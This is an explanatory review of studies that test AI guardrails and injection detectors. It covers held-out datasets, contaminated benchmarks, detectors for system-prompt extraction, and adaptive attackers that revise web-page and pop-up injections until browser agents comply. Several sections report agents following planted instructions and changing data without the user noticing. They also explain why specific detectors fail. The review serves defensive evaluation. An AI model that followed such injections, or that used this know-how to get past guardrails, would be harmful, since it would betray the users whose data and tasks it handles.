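Fomin's main experiment uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The datasets cover direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, indirect injections and attempts to extract secrets, as well as harmless emails, questions and instructions. The detectors are probes applied to a main model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, at the end of the user's message.

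Fomin first tested the probes by ordinary cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test. The stricter version, leave-one-dataset-out, trains the probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one. There were 17 rounds, one for each dataset after Fomin merged a very small one into Mosscap.

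The probe's AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out of training, a drop of 8.4 points. The share of pairs in which the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points for probes on three other main models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families.

Some of this drop may come from differences in scale between the probes' scores. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose best thresholds varied widely. A probe could therefore separate attacks from harmless prompts quite well within a dataset and still lower the combined figure because all its scores ran high. That separation wouldn't help operators much, because they have to choose a threshold before seeing the new traffic.

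Six of the datasets come with official test portions, which allows a comparison of accuracy dataset by dataset:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
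| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row matters most for false alarms. All the emails are harmless, so accuracy is the share that the probe doesn't flag. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails, and one trained without any Enron emails flagged 17.4%. A company that connects its guardrail to a new source of documents could see a similar rise in false alarms.

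Eleven of the 17 datasets consist entirely of attacks or entirely of harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label. This can't be the whole problem, because the largest drop is on Jayavibhav, which is half attacks and half harmless prompts. Across five datasets that contain both, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average. Accuracy on SafeGuard hardly changed, possibly because similar prompts in other datasets stayed in training, which would make leaving SafeGuard out a weak test.

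Results on the remaining datasets vary just as much. The probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, without training on any of them. It caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also depend on the main model. A probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. An average over 17 datasets therefore does not reliably predict how well a probe will do on a new one.

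Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both left out, so training on each had helped with the other. Accuracy on indirect injections barely changed, from 62.3% with one dataset left out to 61.6% with all of them left out, which suggests that the probe didn't learn much that these datasets have in common.

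### Do the detectors learn to recognise datasets?

Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset from its activations. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder. This type of network translates activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature is supposed to stand for one recognisable concept.

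A detector that could use this information doesn't necessarily do so. Emails and coding questions are easy to tell apart for good reasons. Fomin therefore checked how much the detector's weights depend on particular datasets. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature that looked like a good sign of an attack kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. Fomin counts features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) fall below that cut-off. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the share would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

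These shortcuts don't explain the drop in performance by themselves. When Fomin removed all 14, the combined AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify datasets lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had practically no effect. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising 21.4 points on one set of email injections and falling 34.4 points on InjecAgent. This fits Fomin's interpretation that some signals identify both the dataset and the attack. If so, removing the signals that identify datasets would also remove some that help detect attacks.

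Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin doesn't claim to have tried every setting. The experiments also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the datasets contain truly different attacks and no detector could recognise some of them without examples. Either way, ordinary cross-validation overstates how well the detector will do on prompts from a new source.

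### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the detector, so a customer can't run it on a finished product. The alternative is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but 145 were written for the study, and many of those presented a request as academic research or corporate work.

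Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% on public prompts to 49.7% on new ones. Young concludes that benchmark scores may mislead because of contamination (training on the public test prompts), and that operators should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

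The two groups of prompts differ in more than novelty. The study's list of sources adds up to 100 prompts too many, but its other totals imply the following numbers:

| | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 800 | 135 |
| Harmless | 500 | 10 |
| Share harmless | 38% | 7% |

Accuracy counts both attacks caught and harmless prompts passed. A guardrail that rarely flags anything gets most of the 500 harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will be much higher on the public group even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. The published rates don't separate attacks from harmless prompts within each group, but they limit how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guardrail can have passed, and that gives a range for attacks alone:

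| Guardrail | Published gap in accuracy | Public attacks caught | New attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's fall is too large to be due to chance. With 145 new prompts, its accuracy on prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 42%, which is still far below 91%. The gap for Llama Guard 3 practically disappears, since it missed nearly four fifths of the attacks in both groups. The gap for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also practically disappears, and it was small enough to be due to chance anyway.

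A poor guardrail can also have a small gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the attacks and misclassified a third of the harmless prompts. A guardrail that guessed at random would have no gap. An operator who followed Young's advice to choose by the size of the gap would pick a guardrail that performs poorly on everything. The detection rate on new attacks and the false-positive rate, taken together, are a better guide.

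Part of the Granite result may also come from how the study's software interpreted the guardrail's answers. According to Young's error analysis, this guardrail correctly flagged only 49.9% of the attacks but let through only 12.5%. For the rest, the software presumably found no clear verdict in the answer, and Young counted those cases as errors. Young reports that the guardrail replied to the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% of cases, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Young calls this a jailbreak of the guardrail. In a real product, the user would normally not see that reply, and the outcome would depend on whether the surrounding software blocks or passes a prompt when the guardrail gives no verdict.

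### Contamination and its rivals

Contamination is a plausible explanation for Qwen3Guard's fall. The largest public collection in the test contains jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which any developer could have used for training by 2025. But Young didn't inspect the training data and acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination.

The new attacks may just be harder than public benchmark prompts, which often ask for something plainly harmful. The new ones tend to sound like ordinary professional questions. The guardrails together misjudged 96.8% of the attacks with a corporate framing and 76.6% of those framed as research. These two groups make up 75 of the 135 attacks. A guardrail that had never seen a public test prompt could still classify direct requests more accurately than professional-sounding ones. It could also have learned from other examples in the same style as the public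 prompts, which is closer to what Fomin measured than memorising the test is.

Some labels are also debatable. The prompts labeled as attacks in the study's appendix include a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. A content-moderation guardrail has good reason to let both through. Agreement between annotators on the new prompts was high, but two annotators can agree that a prompt tests the limits of a policy even when the guardrail's own policy doesn't forbid it. If a fifth of the new attacks were of this kind, Qwen3Guard's true detection rate would be noticeably higher than the rate in the table, though still much lower than on public prompts.

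Selection could also contribute, because someone writing new attacks for a study will probably favour styles that seem likely to work. Young lists this as a limitation.

A better test could separate these explanations. The tester would write new prompts as direct as the public ones, and also rewrite public requests in the professional style. Detection should drop on the new direct prompts if contamination is responsible. If style is responsible, detection should stay high on those prompts and drop on the rewritten public ones. Both groups would need the same share of harmless prompts, including harmless professional questions, and independent reviewers would have to check the labels against each guardrail's stated policy.

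### A detector that looks for repeated questioning

Some detectors have done very well on held-out attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which tries to stop users from extracting a system prompt over many messages. A small classifier first checks each message by itself. AdvGuard then links each message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so that related attempts form a connected group. Once a group has at least 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether it is unusually large and closely linked. If it is, another classifier judges the pattern of links.

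The team trained on three of four families of extraction attack and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. Mean recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. Each round used about 2,000 test groups, half of them attacks. The only misses were in one family, where about one attack in a thousand went undetected.

The four families use different methods, but they all send many variations on an earlier attempt, which is the behaviour AdvGuard measures. The classifier that judges the links uses only how similar the messages are and how they connect, so new wording makes little difference to it. The left-out family therefore used a new method but still showed the behaviour AdvGuard measures. An attacker who extracts the prompt in a few messages, or whose messages have little in common, would be a harder test. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short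 sessions and stylistically varied queries may evade detection.

The harmless test data weren't new either, since the team split one set of harmless prompts at random into training, validation and test portions. The absence of false positives was therefore measured on prompts from the same set as the training data. In the paper's main test, which mixed attacks into harmless traffic, Nayan and colleagues found recall between 91.14% and 100% and false-positive rates of up to 3.4%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the main test counts single queries rather than finished groups. Still, it is odd that the test on unfamiliar attacks gave better results, probably because judging a prepared group is easier than finding one in mixed traffic.

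### A guardrail tested on attacks by unfamiliar models

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests indirect injections in the business software that agents read from, such as email, chat and customer records. The two researchers, from the software company StackOne, had language models write new attacks for 215 scenarios across 24 of these services. They then trained a small text classifier, AgentRedGuard, on 660 of these attacks and 3,070 harmless tool responses. Two Anthropic models wrote all 660 training attacks.

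They kept several kinds of attack out:

| What was new | Attacks in the test | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Four services | 133 | 99.2% |
| Author: Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% |
| Author: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 85.5% |
| Attacks that start in one service and act through another | 220 | 88.2% |

They also trained three more versions, each without one of the three main types of attack. These versions caught between 81.7% and 88.6% of attacks of the type left out of their training.

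The guardrail did almost as well on new services as on familiar ones, missing under 1% of attacks. When an unfamiliar model wrote the attacks, the guardrail missed 10% to 14.5%. That is a large relative increase in misses, though the samples may also differ in other ways. Dingeto and Leeney describe it as a modest drop in detection.

Even these attackers were somewhat familiar, because every attacking model worked from the same written definitions of the attack types and the same descriptions of the services. The researchers had also chosen the 215 scenarios from 1,731 candidates because attacks in them had at least partly succeeded against one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose a small classifier partly because they expected it to pick up surface features that recur across the attacks. The test therefore shows what happens when another model follows the same instructions. A person who had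 never read them might write quite different attacks.

Guardrails from outside the project caught few of the 133 attacks in new services. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught none, WildGuard caught 1.5% and ProtectAI's detector caught 9.8%. Their developers hadn't trained them on injections in tool responses, and WildGuard is mainly a content moderator, so they faced a new domain, new authors and in some cases a different task. PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of the indirect injections in Fomin's collection, though that test may have used a different size of the model. The gap between 99.2% and zero is stronger evidence for the value of training on the right kind of data than for which guardrail would do better on injections unlike either one's training data.

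AgentRedGuard flagged none of 110 realistic harmless tool responses, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, it would raise a false alarm in roughly four out of ten harmless tasks if the agent read 20 responses per task.

### Updating a guardrail when new attacks appear

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, measured the effect of an unfamiliar form while keeping the requests the same. They took 100 unsafe prompts in plain language and disguised each one in three ways. Llama Guard, in its version with eight billion parameters, flagged these shares:

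| Form of the request | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Plain language | 72% |
| Role-play template | 50% |
| Program code | 20% |
| Encoded text | 12% |

Every row uses the same 100 requests, so differences in subject or harmfulness can't explain the fall. Yang and colleagues call the disguises unseen because guardrails like this one usually train on ordinary language. Llama Guard may also have been unable to decode the encoded text, which is a different weakness from not recognising an attack. Results from the later Llama Guard 4 on encoded requests suggest that developers can close such gaps once they know about them.

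The team's answer is a guardrail that notices unfamiliar prompts and learns from them. AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model, that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also turns each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures how far this lies from the average safe and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. For class c, with average μ_c and a matrix Σ that describes how training prompts vary around their averages, the distance is

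d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)).

Dividing by the usual variation makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar prompts hardly differ. If both distances exceed a threshold, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and starts an update. The update adjusts only a small set of parameters, to limit how much the guardrail forgets.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the new jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard updated the same way. The slowest case took 38 updates. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 on the original kind of prompt was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard.

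These results depend on new attacks looking unusual. The team had already used some jailbreaks in training as examples of unfamiliar input, which probably made similar ones easier to spot. An attack in polite professional prose, like many of those in Young's test, might never trigger an update. A harmless prompt can also be unfamiliar, because the company has launched a new product or entered a new country, and distance alone doesn't show whether it is an attack. If the system learned to treat such prompts as unsafe, it would start blocking the new customers.

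An attack is no longer new once the system has been updated, so the detection rate after an update doesn't measure how well the system handles new attacks. For each new attack, a test should therefore also record how many prompts got through before the first update took effect.

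## Tests by attackers who adapt to the guardrail

A held-out attack is new to a guardrail model, but nobody chose it with that guardrail in mind. Its author may have written it for a different system, and it doesn't change in response to the guardrail. A real attacker can see a prompt fail and try a different one.

Suppose an attack has 100 variants and the guardrail catches 95 of them. A test on randomly chosen variants will give a detection rate of about 95%. An attacker who tries one variant after another will eventually find one of the five that work and can then use it every time, so the detection rate against this attacker falls to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They got past most of the defences over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates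 near zero.

### What a report of an adaptive test has to state

An attacker with more attempts never does worse, so a success rate from an adaptive test means little unless the tester also reports the limits on the attacker:

- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know only that some guardrail exists, may know its design, or may have a full copy.
- **Attempts.** A rate after one attempt and a rate after 64 answer different questions.
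- **Feedback.** A bare refusal helps the attacker less than a score, and a score helps less than the guardrail's written reasons.
- **Time and computing power.** An operator may update the guardrail or close the attacker's account within days.
- **Control.** In an indirect injection, the attacker usually controls one piece of text and not the rest of the page or the user's request.
- **Success.** The tester has to decide in advance whether partial success counts, and whether an attack has to work more than once.
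- **Target.** The test may cover the guardrail alone or the whole system, including the main model.

### Fixed and revised attacks on browser agents

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same injections first as fixed text and then as starting points for an adaptive attacker. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, collected web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection unchanged and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy. The benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages, and 32,187 of them contain injections found on live websites. Each attacked page is paired with a copy that differs only in lacking the injection, so a detector can't score well by recognising the website or topic.

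These injections are probably easier to detect than real attacks in general because of how the team found them. Most candidate pages came from the agent's own injection classifier, and the rest came from a search for suspicious patterns, so injections that both methods missed never entered the benchmark. Three language models then voted twice on each page, and a page needed four of the six votes to stay in. The vote also gives a rough idea of the classifier's precision. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, but only 58,036 live pages survived the vote, so the three models confirmed at most about one flag in nine.

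On the fixed pages, BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the team trained on other pairs from the benchmark, did well. Its accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it caught about 98% of attacks when it read a page's HTML, and it flagged 1.35% of clean pages. When it read the same pages in Markdown, a simple text format, it caught about 94% of attacks and flagged 7.4% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a detector, caught 96% to 97% of attacks but flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages.

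The adaptive test, BrowseSafe-Adapt, attacks agents as they work on a user's task. Before the first attempt, the tester defines what counts as a successful attack. A "goal verifier" then checks for success in the agent's answer, in changes to its files, messages and other data, or in both. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with invented private data.

The first attempt uses the injection as the team found it. If it fails, one language model examines what the agent did and another revises the injection. The revision can change the injection's wording, format and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The sandbox resets to the same state before every attempt, so a later success can't depend on something an earlier attempt left behind. The search ends at the first success or after 64 attempts.

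These are the success rates on 1,024 tasks for seven agents with no separate guardrail. The last column covers only attacks that had to change data, such as by sending a message:

| Agent's model | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
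| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

Results from the fixed injections are almost no help in predicting which agent will resist revised ones. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 at first, with six successful attacks compared with 21 for Sonnet 5. After the attacker revised the injections, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded about three times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5.

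The definition of success also makes a large difference. In a separate test with fixed injections, Chen and colleagues counted an agent as following an injection if it took any step towards carrying out the instruction, even if it didn't finish. By that standard, Sonnet 5 followed injections on at least 19.7% of pages, compared with the 2.1% in the table, which counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal. The two tests used different samples and tools, so the definition may not explain the entire gap.

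Sonnet 5 had correctly flagged the injections on those 19.7% of pages when asked only to classify them. Across fifteen models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged in the classification test. A model's detection rate as a classifier is therefore a poor predictor of how it behaves as an agent. The result also suggests that running the same model separately as a guardrail could stop some injections it would otherwise follow.

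### The same attacker against a guardrail

Chen and colleagues then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the search on the same tasks. The detector read each page in Markdown before the agent did, and a short notice replaced any page the detector flagged.

| | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
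| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| User's task completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages. If each of eight revisions had independently had the remaining 5.5% chance of passing the detector, at least one would have passed on 36% of tasks. The attacker reached its goal on 60% of tasks, even though this nearly always required persuading the agent as well as passing the detector. Revising the pages therefore worked much better than eight independent attempts at the original success rate would have.

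The guardrail still raised the attacker's average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. The attacker's success rate at changing data fell from 82.1% to 66.7%, but attacks that only had to alter the agent's answer still succeeded on 91.3% of tasks.

This protection came with a false-positive rate of 6.9%. On the benchmark's test pages, a stricter threshold brought that rate below 1% for Markdown, but judging by the published scores, the detector then caught only about 84% of the fixed attacks. The team didn't run the adaptive test at that threshold, where attacks would probably succeed more often.

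Of the 862 successful attacks, 14 succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker's goal was to disrupt the user's task. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed data, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack.

### Attacks that hide their purpose

*WARD*, the paper on a web-agent guardrail trained against an evolving attacker, reports much better results from adaptive tests. The developers gave the same attacker up to ten attempts per sample on unfamiliar websites, twice as many as in training, and it succeeded on at most 5.6% of samples. They also tested the guardrail with another team's adaptive attacks on text tasks such as question answering and summarising. About 3% of those attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 92% against Meta's PromptGuard.

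Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested WARD and other defences against a kind of attack that the tests described above apparently didn't cover. The attacks are pop-ups that look like ordinary website notices, and the screenshot doesn't show where the button leads. The team combined six pop-ups with ten websites and three harmful outcomes (downloading a file, typing into a fake sign-in page and granting a permission), which gave 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot, while a browser-use agent also gets a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

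The benchmark records whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, whether it interacts with that page, and whether it is compromised, meaning it performs the harmful action before the defence raises an alarm. It determines all three from page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, so no language model has to judge the result. A compromise is only a proxy for harm, since typing anything into the fake sign-in page counts as one.

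In the fixed version of the test, every defence faced the same 180 pages, with three runs on each. In the adaptive version, the attacker knew how the defence worked but didn't have its weights. It had up to ten rounds per page, including one with the original page, and saw the defence's response after each round. The team then ran the chosen page three more times, so a single lucky success during the search didn't decide the result. These are the compromise rates for some of the defences:

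| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed | Browser-use agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | | 92.0% | |
| WARD (2B) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Image classifier | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

WARD gave almost no protection even on the fixed pages, so adaptation didn't cause its failure. Zhang and colleagues found that it stopped every attack in an older collection of pop-ups that state their malicious request openly. WARD probably learned to recognise text that sounds like an attack, and the notices on the fixed pages don't. Its training may have contributed, because a validator discarded any candidate that it didn't accept as a valid malicious injection, which could have included attacks with innocent wording.

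Part of the increase in the adaptive columns comes from revised pages that persuade the agent more effectively, not from evading a guardrail. The image classifier flagged none of the fixed pages, so better persuasion is the only way its compromise rate could have risen from 89.3% to 95.6%. WARD's increases are about the same size.

Adapting the attack made the most difference against SnapGuard, which had looked like the best defence by far. Nearly all of its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check on the page's general appearance, which an attacker could change without giving up the attack, rather than from anything the pop-up asked for. DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task before the agent carries it out, held up best for browser-use agents. But it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs with those agents, and in 5 of 60 with the other kind. None of the other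 detectors raised a false alarm in these runs, but the runs covered only 20 different pages, so their false-positive rates could still be as high as 14%.

The paper's headline compromise rates under adaptive attack average 92.0% for browser-use agents and 91.9% for computer-use agents. These averages include four defences that only add instructions or examples to the agent's prompt. Without those defences, the averages are about 90% and 92%, compared with roughly 75% for both kinds of agent on the fixed pages. An agent that falls for about nine in ten attacks with no defence also provides little protection when a guardrail misses a pop-up. A stronger agent might resist many of those.

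### Retraining on the attacks that got through

Zhang and colleagues then did what many operators would do and retrained WARD on the attack pages it had missed.

| | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| Compromises, browser-use agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, browser-use agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |

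The harmless pop-ups came from the same pages but had a legitimate notice instead of the attacker's text and no harmful destination. On harmless pop-ups from the older collection, the false-positive rate rose from zero to 45.6% for computer-use agents and 42.1% for browser-use agents. The retrained detector seems to have learned to treat pop-ups of this kind as attacks. If one pop-up in 100 were malicious and the detector caught every malicious one, only about 2.5% of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 38.9%, and 1.3% at 76.7%.

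Zhang and colleagues describe retraining on attack pages but mention no harmless counterparts. *DARWIN*'s guardrail went wrong in a similar way when its developers trained it without harmless examples. Even with such examples, the problem may be hard to solve from a screenshot alone, because real and fake sign-in requests can look the same when the destination isn't visible. A guardrail would need other information, such as where the sign-in button leads.

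The 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper doesn't describe separate pages for training and testing, so the retrained detector may have been tested on the same pages it was trained on. The result applies only to the old, fixed pages. The paper doesn't report a new search against the retrained detector, but an attacker would now look for pages that it misses.

BrowseSafe-Guard suggests that better training data can reduce false positives without stopping an adaptive attacker. Its training data paired every attacked page with a clean copy, and its false-positive rate stayed far lower, though the clean copies weren't designed to look like attacks. The adaptive attacker still succeeded on 84% of tasks. To judge a patch, an operator needs the patched guardrail's false-positive rate on harmless items that resemble the new attacks, its detection rate on new examples, and the result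 of a fresh search for attacks that get past it.

### When the scorer is wrong

An automated attacker relies on a scorer to identify which attempts worked. If the scorer is wrong, the attacker pursues the wrong attacks and the reported success rate is also wrong. This happened with some of OpenAI's attacking models during the development of GPT‑Red.

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks wrongly counted as successes. They work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where they train an attacking model against guardrails for financial services. Manual checks of earlier tests had shown that the count of successful attacks was too high. This can happen when a guardrail is offline or a judge misreads a refusal, but the paper concentrates on two other kinds of false success.

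In the first case, the attacker must write a text that contains a particular item of personal data, such as a given phone number, and that the detector fails to flag. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector hasn't failed by not flagging the text, but a careless scorer will count it as a failure. The team's training loop therefore gives no credit unless the required item is present.

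This check can wrongly reject texts in which the attacker has disguised the item but left it readable, which would hide real weaknesses. On 800 test questions about texts from the attacking model, an older language-model check accepted 13.5% of the cases where the item was missing and rejected 11.0% of those where it was present. Jev, a model built for quick decisions like these, made these errors in 2.5% and 3.0% of cases.

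In the second kind, the guardrailed system does something undesirable, but not what the attacker was trying to achieve. For example, an attack meant to break one policy may produce a reply that breaks another. The scorer was supposed to judge each reply against the chosen goal and reject unrelated failures. But Liu and colleagues found 274 cases in which their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted an attack as successful although its written reasons suggested a different failure. One author reviewed all 274 and confirmed that none had achieved the chosen goal.

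Jev rejected 223 of these 274 false successes, or 81%. The rate alone doesn't show that Jev can recognize false successes, because a scorer that rejected everything would get 100%. On the general collection of recorded attacks, Jev also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited, and many of those were presumably real. Jev seems to pick out false successes, but part of its 81% comes from being stricter overall.

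Agreement with the existing judge, Opus, doesn't show which scorer is right. Another small model agreed with Opus on 92.3% of recorded attacks after training on Opus's labels, but that training would have taught it Opus's mistakes too. The 274 cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how common false successes are. They also come from one company and one reviewer. The team hasn't tested whether a better scorer would produce a better attacker.

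Scoring errors do more damage when an attacker gets many attempts. Suppose a scorer wrongly credits one failed attempt in 100, and the search stops at the first credited success. Even if all 64 attempts at a task would fail, there is a 47% chance (1 − 0.99^64) that the scorer credits one of them. Rerunning each attack scored as successful, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes many of these errors if they are random, but not if the judge consistently misscores a certain kind of reply. Server logs and changes to data are more dependable when the attack's goal is one that they can confirm, and a person should check at least a sample of the other results.

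### How much access is realistic

Critics can object that these tests give attackers help they wouldn't have in practice. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker knows the user's task and sees the defence's explanation or measurements after a failed attempt. BrowseSafe-Adapt lets its attacker repeat the same task from the same starting state and study what the agent did each time. Someone who plants text on a public web page often doesn't know which agent will read it or what the user has asked for, and may never find out why an attempt failed.

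Nasr and colleagues reply that these tests are meant to find out whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result can't be put down to a weak attacker. Attackers can also often get the access they need. WARD's developers have published its code and models, so anyone can run a private copy and read its explanations. An attacker can open an account with a commercial agent and practise on their own pages.

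Some attacks work even if the attacker has never tested them on the target. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that a set of guardrails stopped every fixed attack on one set of harmful requests. The same guardrails let through 71% of the requests when the researchers adapted the attack to them, and 33% when they developed the attack without access to that system. Zhang and colleagues also took pages that had worked against one agent and tried them on two others, with average compromise rates between 84% and 95%. They kept the same defence in place, so the result shows that an attacker can succeed without access to the agent, but it doesn't show that an attack made for one guardrail will get past another.

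The reply is convincing for an operator who wants to use a guardrail as the only barrier against serious harm, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause that harm. It is less convincing if the aim is to predict how many attacks will succeed in ordinary traffic. Few attackers will make 64 tailored attempts at one goal, and neither BrowseSafe-Adapt nor the test by Zhang and colleagues blocks an attacker after repeated alarms. But suspending accounts would do little against someone who plants text on websites.

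If testers report the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts, an operator can choose the figure that fits the attackers it expects and see how quickly protection declines if they are more persistent. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, the success rate was 1.4% for the original injection, 60% within 8 attempts, 70% within 16 and 84% within 64.

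## What is known from guardrails in production

Live traffic contains the real mix of attacks and harmless requests, which no test set reproduces exactly. It would be the best place to measure a guardrail model if the operator knew which requests were attacks. Reviewers can check which blocked requests were attacks, but the attacks the guardrail misses are hidden among a huge number of harmless requests.

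### Estimating the attacks that nobody saw

When a guardrail misses an attack, it raises no alarm, so the operator finds out only if a user complains, a researcher reports the attack or an employee happens to notice it. Fewer alarms could therefore mean either that attackers have given up or that they have found a way past the guardrail.

Operators can estimate the number of missed attacks by reviewing a random sample of the requests that passed. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of them and find two attacks. The estimate is then 200 missed attacks per million passed requests, with an exact 95% interval of about 24 to 722. If the guardrail also catches 1,000 attacks for every million requests it passes, its estimated detection rate is 1,000/1,200, or 83%, with an interval of 58% to 98%. To estimate the number of misses to within about 20%, reviewers would have to find around 100 of them, which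 at this rate means reading half a million requests.

Reviewers can estimate the number of missed attacks with less reading if they sample more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold. If they read one in ten of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, each attack they find counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second. This works well if most missed attacks scored near the threshold. If many scored far below it, the estimate will depend on a few attacks found by chance.

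Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly call one harmless request in 10,000 an attack, one of the two finds in the example could easily be an error. They may also miss disguised attacks that got past the guardrail.

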